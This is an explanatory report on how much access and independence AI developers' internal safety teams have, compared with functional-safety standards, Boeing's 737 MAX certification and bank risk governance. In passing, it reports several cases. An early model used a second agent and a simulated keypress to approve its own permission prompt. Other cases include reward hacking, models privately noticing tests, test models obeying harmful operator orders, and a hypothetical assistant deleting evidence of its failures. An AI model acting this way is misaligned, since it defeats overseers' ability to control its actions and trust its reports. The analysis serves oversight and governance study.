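# Access rights and independence of internal safety teams inside AI developers

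## What internal safety teams do, and what access and independence mean

An internal safety team is a group of employees who find out whether their AI company's models are dangerous and advise on what to do about it. The team might test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives its users, or whether it works around restrictions its operators set. Such teams go by many names (preparedness, alignment, safeguards, red team), and the term "safety function" covers all of them.

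Companies began to publish rules for this work in 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve developers that had done so by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The policies mostly name capabilities that would be dangerous and commit the company to tests and precautions. The testers work for the company they are checking, so readers of their conclusions need to know what the testers could see (their access) and how free they were to reach an unwelcome conclusion and argue for it (their independence).

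### One model from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a convenient model to follow because Anthropic described most of the steps in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks.

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. The model first learns to predict text. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. A safety team could examine the data, the graders and the transcripts of the attempts at this stage. Anthropic's staff automatically screened a significant fraction of the transcripts and ran behavioural tests throughout training. They saw some reward hacking, in which a model exploits the grader to score well instead of doing the task, but could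 not tell how this behaviour would carry over into real use.

During training, developers must decide whether to continue. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made this decision in the summer of 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. By late September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier, ideally a safety case (an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable).

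Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints or snapshots. Safety teams can test these to track the model's abilities before it is finished. For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic ran automated tests on several snapshots and on a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards against harmful requests, and reported the highest score any of them reached. Trials with human experts take longer, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot, which staff judged comparable to the final model based on the automated scores. This is a reasonable compromise, but it means the slowest and most realistic tests used a model slightly different from the one released.

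The company must decide from these results whether the model has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger precautions. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity for the first time. Its policy requires safeguards at that level even during development. Companies differ on when such testing must happen. METR found that Microsoft commits to a preliminary screening during initial training, after it, and again before deployment. Google DeepMind ties its risk assessment to the first external deployment, though it does parts of the work earlier.

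Internal deployment comes next, often well before customers see anything. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that models at this stage get little outside oversight although they do some of the most sensitive work in the company, such as writing training code and generating training data. A model with bad aims could plant vulnerabilities in that code or corrupt the data for its successor. (They count any model that does such work, even one already on sale. Much of the earlier literature reserves the term for models that only the developer can use.)

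Anthropic gave its staff access to snapshots of earlier models as soon as tests during training looked acceptable. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour hold before internal use. During the hold, a small group from its alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen checks in parallel, one of which replayed a week of real internal coding requests through the model. The group recommended proceeding based on the findings, research leadership reviewed the recommendation, and internal use began on February 24.

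Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with early versions, and conceded that it found the most concerning ones only through monitoring after the hold had ended. In one episode from the monitoring logs, an early version started a second agent and wrote a script that simulated a keypress to approve a command when a permission prompt appeared. The company explained that bad behaviour was rare and tended to occur in very long sessions that the automated tests could not imitate, and that a small test group could not supply the variety of real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the company paused internal access to a model after limited use exposed new kinds of failure that its tests had missed.

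At public release, the company decides who gets the model and with what safeguards. Anthropic's specialists wrote up their findings on Mythos Preview, took comments from colleagues and sent the results to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's safety policy, who determined how the model changed the company's overall risk assessment. Anthropic then gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work and withheld it from everyone else. The company said its safety policy had not required this restriction, so someone who had read only the policy would not have predicted the most important decision about the model. Safety work also continues after release, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments.

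### Four kinds of access

Testers can have different degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, they send inputs and read outputs, much as a customer does. With white-box access, they can also inspect the weights, watch the activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to an answer) and retrain the model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out which tests each degree permits. To provoke a forbidden answer, a black-box tester has to search by trial and error, while a white-box tester can also calculate which change to the input pushes the model hardest towards that answer. Retraining can bring out abilities the model has but doesn't normally show, and only white-box access permits it in full.

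Anthropic's researchers read Mythos Preview's internal activity during its main behavioural tests and found signs in about 29% of transcripts that the model was privately considering whether it was in a test. Nobody could have got that figure from the model's answers alone, and it affects how far to trust all the other results.

The second kind of access is to training data and training records. Sources disagree on whether "white-box" access includes training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that it typically does not, and Casper and colleagues class data, source code and documentation separately as "outside-the-box" access. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes training data in its definition of white-box. A company that promises "white-box access" could therefore mean either, so it is worth asking specifically about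 training data.

Training records matter most for finding the causes of a model's faults. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes an example, in a passage that *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* reproduces. Versions of the models under test would often obey harmful instructions from an operator, even placing orders for black-market fentanyl. Any tester who could prompt the models could have found this behavior, but Anthropic's investigators needed training records to discover that the company had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful operator instructions. They thought this omission was part of the cause, but not all of it.

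Internal test results and usage logs are a third kind. They include the prompts and scoring rules behind a published score, the monitoring of staff use, and incident reports. They are valuable partly because small samples can miss rare behavior. Through monitoring, Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of Mythos Preview's completions. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, a tester who drew 5,000 completions at random would have a 61% chance of seeing none (0.9999 to the power 5,000). A company that logs all its internal use has a far larger sample, drawn from real work. Employees do not automatically see such material, either. METR reports that OpenAI employees may request a summary of the test results, with limits for highly sensitive information.

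The last kind of access is to the meeting or document in which the company decides on a launch. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an auditor might ask for board minutes, approval emails, the threads in which staff escalated a problem, or a seat at the meeting. Without any of these, a safety team may never learn whether its warning reached the person who decided. Attending the meeting may give the team only an advisory right, which is a right to be heard before someone else decides. Stop authority is a separate power to halt or delay training, internal deployment or release, and policies do not always make clear which of the two a team has. Fortune (2025) reported that Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, told an interviewer that the committee can "request delays of model releases". How much power this gives the committee depends largely on what happens when someone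 refuses such a request.

### What makes a checker independent

Independence means that checkers are free from the influence of the people they check. By the standards of professional auditing, no internal team has much of it. Brundage and colleagues consider even a company's internal audit department not independent enough to give credible assurance by itself. They note that in other fields, an outside auditor's independence comes into doubt once a single client supplies 10% or 15% of its fees. An employee, by comparison, gets 100% of their salary from the company. Internal teams are therefore best compared by how independent they are, and six questions help to establish this. Banks answer these questions by splitting risk work into three lines: those who take risks, those who oversee them, and internal auditors who check both.

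- Who appoints the checker? A research chief who picks the head of safety can pick someone agreeable.
- Whom does it report to? TNW, a technology news site, set out the dispute over OpenAI's decision to place safety inside its research organisation. The company's argument was that safety staff then take part in decisions about a model from the start. Critics answered that a team inside research has less leverage to delay a product. Both can be true, since the arrangement plausibly buys access at the price of independence.
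- Who sets its pay and budget? Pay includes company shares, whose value may depend on successful launches. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor of an AI company from holding any direct stake in it. The budget matters as well, because a team that cannot get computing time cannot run its tests.
- Who can overrule it? At OpenAI an internal advisory group recommends safeguards and the leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, with a board committee overseeing the decision, according to a passage of company policy in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). METR's comparison has other patterns. At Cohere, a Canadian developer, the chief scientist has the final word on whether a product is safe to ship, and at Naver, a South Korean one, the board or its risk committee does.
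- Does anyone record a disagreement? A written dissent stops nothing by itself, but it raises the cost of overruling the checker, because a board or a court may read it later.
- Who can dismiss the checker, and on what grounds? If the answer is the person whose launch it has just opposed, good answers to the other questions count for less.

A safety team can have extensive access without independence, or independence without much access. Suppose a company is about to release a coding assistant. Its testing team has the weights, the training records and every usage log, and it finds that the model sometimes deletes the evidence of its own failed attempts. The team reports to the head of product, who thinks the problem is minor and launches anyway. A second team reports to the board and could have asked the board to stop the launch, but it receives only a two-page summary from the product division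 with the words "testing complete, no blocking issues". Giving the first team more access or the second more independence would not have helped.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what outsiders know about these arrangements comes from the companies themselves, mainly through their published policies. A policy is good evidence of who holds formal authority but weak evidence of what happens under pressure. Policies also go out of date quickly. METR's December 2025 comparison quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic had adopted version 3.0 by the following February. Looser public promises deserve even more caution. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme that followed appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't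 be enough* (2026).

System cards and risk reports are more informative than policies because they describe events, but the company chooses which events to include. Admissions against the company's own interest, such as Anthropic's about the 24-hour hold, are probably the most reliable part, and claims about how thorough the testing was are less reliable. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on April 7 and amended it three days later to make clear that its staff had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but outsiders had no obvious way to spot the problem. A reviewer with access to the full text helps somewhat. For a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed every redacted passage to an internal stress-testing team and to METR, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

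Witnesses under oath can be punished for lying, unlike people giving interviews, but they answer only what lawyers think to ask, often years after the events. Letters from staff come from people who were there, but the signers are self-selected, and confidentiality agreements may keep them from giving the details readers would need to check their claims. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. That list does not include the press or the public, so the best-informed complaints may never become public.

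Press reports can reveal what companies would rather not publish, but they usually rely on sources the reader cannot assess. The Financial Times reported in 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. In an update to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), TNW noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and admitted that TNW itself had not asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. Both sides accepted that senior staff within existing teams now held responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk. They disagreed over whether that amounts to disbanding a team. In such disputes, the facts both sides accept are generally more useful than the term either side uses to describe them.

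Only experiments vary access while holding the model fixed. Researchers can plant a flaw in a model, give groups of auditors different degrees of access and see which groups find it. The setting is artificial because the auditors know there is something to find and have no launch deadline. The method also works only for access, since no company is likely to assign its reporting lines at random. Evidence on independence has to come from comparing organisations that differ in many other ways too.

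## Functional safety: how independent an assessor must be

In 1998 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published IEC 61508, a general standard for protective systems that rely on electronics or software, such as emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants and railways. It sets a minimum level of independence for whoever checks such a system, which rises with the harm a failure could cause, and gives the checker a broad right of access. AI companies' safety teams also face the question of how much independence is enough, and the standard offers a detailed answer, though it was not written with them in mind.

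Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a protective system acting when something goes wrong. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university course text, contrasts it with passive protection such as firewalls and dikes. A thick vessel wall protects people without having to act, while a pressure sensor that triggers a valve protects them only if the sensor, controller and valve all work when needed, possibly after years idle. When programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many engineers doubted that software belonged in such systems, because its faults could stay hidden until unusual conditions set them off.

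### Safety integrity levels

The standard grades each protective function by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Lundteigen gives separate failure targets for functions that act less than once a year and for those in frequent or constant use.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or constant use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
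| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The company estimates how much risk the plant would pose without the safety function and decides how much risk to accept. The gap between the two determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL). Some industries exclude SIL 4 because they think nobody can realistically build and run a function that reliable, but many railway signalling functions meet it.

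These numbers work best for hardware that wears out at a known rate, and badly for programming errors or requirements that nobody thought of. To deal with those errors and omissions, the standard prescribes working methods that become stricter at higher levels. In a functional safety assessment, an assessor judges whether the engineers used the methods properly and whether the result is good enough.

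### What the assessor may see and conclude

Clause 8 of the standard's first part governs the assessment. In the draft of the first edition (IEC, 1997), the clause gives assessors a right of access to everyone involved in any stage of the system's life, and to all relevant information and equipment, including software. It makes no exception for trade secrets, although what counts as "relevant" is open to some dispute. The assessment also covers the tools engineers used, such as compilers.

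Assessors must cover every phase from first concept to decommissioning. They look at the work done since the last assessment and at whether the company acted on earlier recommendations. They may assess one phase at a time or several together, but they must do at least one assessment before the hazard is present. For a chemical plant, this means before dangerous material enters the process.

The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), a British industry guide, distinguishes a functional safety assessment from two narrower checks. An audit establishes whether people follow the company's procedures, and validation establishes whether the finished system meets its specification. An assessor must also judge whether the specification itself is adequate. The association, citing a paper from Britain's safety regulator, attributes almost half of past serious incidents to specification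 errors. It adds that the worst gaps tend to be in areas nobody addressed at all. This is a strong argument for broad access, because an assessor who sees only the documents the project team selected will have trouble noticing what is missing from them.

The assessor can recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection, but cannot enforce the recommendation. In the terms used for AI developers, clause 8 gives the assessor an advisory right and excellent access, but no stop authority. Both the assessors and the managers responsible for safety in the phases under review must approve the assessment plan. This prevents either side from setting the scope alone, but it also lets the managers bargain for a narrower scope.

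The written report makes it harder for assessors to reach a verdict that the evidence doesn't support. According to ABB, an engineering company that sells such systems, assessors must record in it exactly what they examined, the evidence they used, the conditions they assumed and how they classified each departure from the standard. Readers can therefore check whether the departures behind a qualified acceptance were trivial or serious.

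Some of the association's advice is less reassuring. It suggests that the assessor may need to be less critical and more understanding if a project team becomes defensive. This is a sensible way to get engineers to talk, and the association sees assessment as collaborative. But it could also gradually lead an assessor to a more lenient verdict, which is presumably one reason the standard also regulates who can be the assessor.

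### Who may assess

IEC's draft contains two tables of the minimum independence required of an assessor. One covers the design and construction of the protective system and is based on SIL. The other covers the remaining phases, such as hazard analysis, installation and operation, and is based on the consequence of a failure. Both follow the same pattern, so a single table can show them.

| Who assesses | SIL 1, or minor injury | SIL 2, or one death or serious permanent injury | SIL 3, or several deaths | SIL 4, or very many deaths |
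|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Minimum | Minimum for familiar designs | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| Independent department | No recommendation | Minimum for novel or complex designs | Minimum for familiar designs | Insufficient |
| Independent organisation | No recommendation | No recommendation | Minimum for novel or complex designs | Minimum |

*Functional Safety Assessments*, from Yokogawa, another supplier of safety systems, reproduces the SIL table from the 2010 edition, which follows the same pattern as the 1997 draft. In the draft, the minimum levels were "highly recommended", and a company that went below them was supposed to record its reasons, but Yokogawa's key to the later table describes them as the minimum required. Where one system performs several functions, the function with the highest SIL sets the level of independence for all of them.

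At SIL 2 and SIL 3 the choice between two rows depends on the design. The draft lists five circumstances that favour the stricter row:

- little experience with similar designs
- greater complexity
- a more novel design
- more novel technology
- few standardised design features

*Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) adapted the rules for American mines and added a lack of service history to the list of conditions. The list makes sense because people checking something new have fewer earlier cases to compare it with, so they depend more on the designers' own account. A frontier AI model would plausibly meet every condition, so a developer that borrowed this scheme would usually need the more independent assessor.

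An "independent organisation" may be part of the company whose work it assesses. Sammarco and Fries define an independent person as someone without direct responsibility for the work under assessment, and an independent department as one separate from the departments doing that work. Their third party can be a division or subsidiary of the same company if its management and other resources are separate. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* reproduces an IEC answer that a company with a skilled internal unit, separately managed and resourced, may be able to use it even where the table requires an independent organisation. A small company, by contrast, may have to hire outsiders even to meet the requirement for an independent person.

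An AI developer's internal safety team is therefore not disqualified in principle, even at the highest level, but it would need its own management and resources. A team that gets its computing budget from the research division whose models it tests would have trouble meeting that requirement.

Drawing on training courses, Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) reports that engineers widely misunderstand these rules. Companies often reuse at SIL 3 an arrangement that was acceptable at SIL 2, and discover the problem late, when the assessors are already part of the project team and reporting lines are hard to change. Intertek sells independent assessments, so it has an interest in finding this problem, but its explanation of the rules is still useful. It explains that independence protects against people confirming their own beliefs, which is a different danger from technical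 error. The paper does not measure how much protection each grade provides. The tables record the considered judgement of experienced engineers, not experimental results.

### Road vehicles

Carmakers use a related standard, ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018. It assigns hazards an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. The level depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. For each important check, the standard then sets one of four grades of independence.

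| Grade | What it means |
|---|---|
| I0 | The company should do the check, and if it does, someone other than the author must carry it out |
| I1 | The company must do the check, with someone other than the author |
| I2 | The checker must also come from outside the author's team and report to a different direct superior |
| I3 | The checker must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and release authority |

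Release authority is the power to approve a product for production. I3 is therefore the first level at which the checker must be outside the authority of the department that made the product and wants it released. For the overall functional safety assessment, the standard sets no requirement at ASIL A and specifies I0 at B, I2 at C and I3 at D. Even I3 allows the assessor to come from inside the company, so on paper the top automotive grade is somewhat weaker than IEC's requirement at SIL 4. The difference may be small in practice, given how IEC defines an independent organisation.

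The review of the hazard analysis is an exception, because it needs the most independent reviewer (I3) at every level. If a team wrongly grades a hazard as A instead of D, everything that follows will get weaker checks. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer's decision on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

### New editions and AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 was still current in early December 2026. Genorma's tracking page, *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, shows that voting on the third edition closed on November 13, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects publication in early 2027. A 2025 draft, excerpted in iTeh Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, moves the independence rules into a binding annex with separate tables for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment. The 1997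 draft had no such table for verification and left the degree of independence required there to industry-specific standards. The 2025 draft would thus extend the independence rules from the final assessor to the people who do the routine checking. ISO's road-vehicle committee is also working on a third edition of ISO 26262.

AI fits poorly into the existing scheme. According to Lundteigen, the 2010 edition does not permit AI in safety functions, and the obstacles are basic. Engineers cannot verify a system against a specification that exists only implicitly in the training data, and they cannot review a trained network line by line as they would ordinary code.

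The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody can yet specify adequate methods. The draft third edition covers Class I software, and Class II software if developers also follow a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, it covers only the hardware that runs the software. Neither its scope nor its list of changes contains a special rule on who may assess AI, so the general independence tables would presumably apply.

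All of this concerns AI inside a protective function, such as a network that determines when to stop a machine. A general-purpose chatbot has no single defined function and no agreed failure rate, so nobody could sensibly assign it a SIL. Only the standard's rules about people, such as how independent an assessor must be, carry over to chatbots.

### A shutdown system at SIL 3

Suppose a company is building a chemical reactor that could burst if the pressure gets too high, killing several workers. Pressure sensors feed a safety controller, which closes the supply valve when the pressure exceeds a set limit. The hazard analysis assigns this function safety integrity level 3 (SIL 3). If the pressure becomes dangerously high once every two years and the shutdown fails one time in 2,000, the company would expect a burst about once every 4,000 years, provided the calculation has missed nothing.

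A member of the design team may not assess the system, and not having worked on the project isn't enough to qualify an individual engineer. If the company has built many such reactors with the same controller, a separate department can do the assessment. If the controller is new or its logic is unusually complicated, the company needs an independent organisation, either an outside firm or an internal unit with its own management and resources.

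The assessor agrees a plan with the company, then asks for the evidence. The 61508 Association's list of typical documents includes the hazard studies, the calculation behind the SIL, the safety requirements, the change procedures and proof that the staff are competent. In the mining version, the assessor also picks verification tests and watches them run. The right of access covers people too, so the assessor can question the programmer directly instead of having to accept the project manager's summary.

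The association finds that specifications often omit how quickly a function must respond. Suppose the assessor notices this omission and asks for a test. The valve takes twelve seconds to close, but the pressure could reach bursting point in eight. The assessor recommends rejection because the system would not prevent the accident, even though every component works as its manufacturer promised.

Under Sammarco and Fries's guidance, the report must then list the actions needed for acceptance, and the supplier is responsible for completing them. The company might fit a faster valve or lower the pressure limit, repeat its tests and return to the assessor. The association expects the assessment to confirm before start-up that the company has resolved all earlier recommendations, so the company cannot avoid dealing with the rejection by commissioning a more favourable report on the next phase.

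Clause 8 gives the assessor no means of stopping a plant manager who starts the reactor despite a rejection. The pressure to comply is commercial and legal. Lundteigen notes that companies without evidence of safety can lose access to the market or have to halt operations, and the association points to severe legal penalties for owners who neglect their duty of care. A written rejection would be very damaging evidence after an accident. An AI company's safety team may have similar access and write an equally clear report, but its recommendation will carry less weight if no regulator or court is likely to ask for it.

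### The 737 MAX: expert checkers on the company's payroll

In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees make some safety findings on its behalf, because they know the aircraft and the agency lacks the staff. The FAA used to appoint these employees, but under an arrangement Boeing entered in 2009, the company selected and managed its own. Around 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit, and an FAA office of a few dozen oversaw them. The unit's members had access to designs, tests and colleagues that outside assessors rarely get.

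The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the angle of flight was too steep. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of the US House transportation committee, describes several failures by Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as an extension of an existing system, because calling it new might bring more certification work and pilot training. An employee with delegated FAA authority agreed. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the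 result catastrophic, whereas the company's safety analysis assumed a reaction within about four seconds. Employees with delegated authority knew about the session but did not tell the FAA.

The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from November 2016. Of the delegated employees who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These are the perceptions of people who chose to respond, and they do not establish that pressure caused any particular mistake. The committee's majority staff wrote the report, which in places argues a case against Boeing. But in 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities had also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing unit, so the finding does not depend on the committee alone.

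Information also failed to reach FAA officials in other ways. In 2016, Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training told investigators they did not. In a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. The two pilots were not acting as the FAA's representatives, so making the delegated employees more independent would not have directly addressed this part of the problem.

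Employing the checkers elsewhere might not have been enough. The House committee described FAA managers overruling their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. An expert committee that the transportation secretary had appointed concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound overall and recommended keeping it. These positions are compatible, because a regulator probably cannot certify a modern airliner without the manufacturer's engineers, even though those engineers can be too exposed to pressure from their employer to do the job well.

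Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individuals a manufacturer selects and assign them advisers within the agency. These individuals may contact the FAA directly, and supervisors who interfere with their work face civil penalties. The act also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. It bars the FAA from delegating certain findings on critical design features until the agency has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. This last rule resembles IEC's approach, since it requires a more independent check where the usual assumptions are least secure.

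The pressure continued after the law changed. In 2021, the FAA told Boeing that about a third of a small sample of delegated employees had described an environment that did not support their independence. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salary decisions and furlough rankings.

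## Banks: risk officers, model validators and internal auditors

Bank regulators have given boards of directors a say over the pay and dismissal of the most senior checkers, to try to protect them from the kind of pressure that Boeing's managers could exert. Researchers have been able to study whether independent checkers make a difference because banks are numerous, fairly similar and required to publish a lot of data.

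### The three lines

Suppose a bank's lending team wants to lend $200 million to a property company. The team is taking the risk, so it belongs to the first line. It must judge whether the company can repay, and it remains responsible for the loan if that judgement is wrong. The risk department, in the second line, sets a ceiling on the bank's total lending to property companies and checks whether this loan would take the bank over it. Internal auditors, the third line, might review fifty past loans to find out whether the risk department noticed every breach of the ceiling and whether anyone responded. They would not normally reassess the new loan itself.

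The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, defines the first line as any unit that earns revenue, cuts costs, supports services to customers or supplies technology to the rest of the bank, though it ordinarily exempts legal departments. By this definition, researchers who train a commercial AI model would be in the first line. The OCC also says that no first-line executive should oversee a risk unit, so an AI company that put its safety team under its head of research would not meet this standard.

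### Rules on chief risk officers and chief auditors

The OCC's heightened standards date from 2014 and apply to national banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), part of its Regulation YY, covers bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. The Code of Federal Regulations contains the same provisions on the risk officer's pay and reporting line for holding companies with between $50 billion and $100 billion. The main international text is *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which brings together supervisors from the major financial centres. The committee has no legal power over banks, but national supervisors draw on its principles.

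| The chief risk officer's position | OCC heightened standards | Federal Reserve, Regulation YY | Basel principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | One level below the chief executive | To both the chief executive and the board's risk committee | To the board or its risk committee |
| Access to the board | Unrestricted | Direct, with reports to the risk committee at least quarterly | Direct, including meetings without executive directors |
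| Appointment and dismissal | Board or risk committee approves both | Company must appoint an experienced officer; no rule on dismissal | Board or risk committee approves both; the bank discloses a removal and discusses the reasons with its supervisor |
| Pay | Board or risk committee approves it | Must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk | Board or risk committee approves it, along with the budget |
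| Information | Duty to assess the bank's material risks, backed by standards for gathering risk data | Company must have systems for identifying and reporting risks | Access to every business line that could create material risk |

The Federal Reserve's rule is the weakest on job security. It does not stop a chief executive from dismissing a risk officer for inconvenient warnings, although the officer's direct line to the risk committee would make the reason harder to hide. Basel's requirement to disclose a risk officer's departure is easy to meet and probably useful, because outsiders cannot see the officer's warnings.

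Internal auditors get stronger protection. Under the OCC's standards, the board's audit committee approves the chief auditor's appointment, removal and pay, as well as the audit plan. Under the Basel principles, auditors should also have full access to the bank's records, including the minutes of its decision-making bodies, and their reports should reach the board without managers filtering them. Few safety teams at AI companies are likely to have a similar right to see how a launch decision was made.

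The OCC also addresses unrecorded disagreement. When the risk department's assessment differs significantly from that of a first-line unit, the department should tell the chief executive and either the board or its risk committee. When its assessment differs from the chief executive's, it should tell the board or its risk committee, so that directors know about the disagreement even if the chief executive's view prevails.

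None of the three texts requires a bank to give its risk chief a veto over individual deals. The second line's power comes mostly from setting limits in advance and reporting breaches. The American rules also differ from functional safety in what triggers them. The IEC standard ties independence to the harm a failure could cause, while the bank rules tie it mainly to the bank's size, which is easier to measure but a cruder guide to danger. (The OCC can extend its standards to a smaller bank that it considers unusually complex or risky.)

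### Model validation and effective challenge

Banks use statistical models to grade borrowers, set prices and estimate losses, so one faulty model can affect thousands of decisions. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on this problem (numbered SR 11-7 by the Federal Reserve). It asked banks to have their models validated, generally by people who had not built or used them and had no stake in the result.

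A bank may use a model to estimate value at risk, defined here as the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 5% of trading days. Validators first assess the model's conceptual soundness by examining its data and mathematics and changing its assumptions one at a time to see how far the estimate moves. Once the bank is using the model, they monitor whether markets or products have changed in ways that undermine it, and may compare its results with those of other models. They also compare its past predictions with actual losses. In a year of 250 trading days, losses should exceed the estimate about 12 times. If they exceed it 30 times, the model is understating the risk.

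The guidance called the principle behind all this "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get something changed. It named three conditions:

- Incentives: challengers should be separate enough from the developers, and paid in such a way, that they have reason to find faults.
- Competence: they need the technical skill to understand the model.
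- Influence: they need enough authority, standing and support from senior managers for people to act on their findings.

The guidance treated independence as a means of getting incentives right and said explicitly that it was not an end in itself. It allowed a model's developers to do some of the validation if an independent party reviewed their work critically. A completely independent validator who cannot follow the mathematics will find few problems. The guidance also said that control staff should have authority to restrict a model's use, which is a limited form of stop authority.

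### What US regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The new text keeps the principle of effective challenge and still calls for expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. But it says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk department, and its section on roles does not repeat the 2011 sentence about restricting a model's use. It also allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete if the need is urgent and extra controls are in place.

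The bigger change may be in enforcement. Under the new guidance, failure to comply will not lead to supervisory criticism, although regulators can still act if poor model management results in unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's handbook for examiners on model risk.

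The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too novel and fast-changing. It therefore covers how a bank should validate a traditional credit-scoring formula, but leaves the bank to decide how to validate a chatbot that helps its loan officers. The agencies said in April that they would ask the public for information on banks' use of AI. Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, told Congress in *Statement of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026) that the agencies had revised the guidance "to avoid impeding banks' use of AI".

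In a Federal Register (2025) notice on December 30, the OCC also proposed raising the asset threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would cut the number of institutions covered from 38 to eight. It called the standards extremely prescriptive and argued that the excluded banks could design arrangements better suited to their business. Its most plausible estimate of the savings was about $67 million, assuming most of the excluded banks would cut the relevant staff by 10%. The OCC acknowledged that those banks might put fewer resources into managing risk but considered the danger low. It also asked whether to abolish the standards entirely. As of August 24, 2026, the regulation still had the $50 billion threshold.

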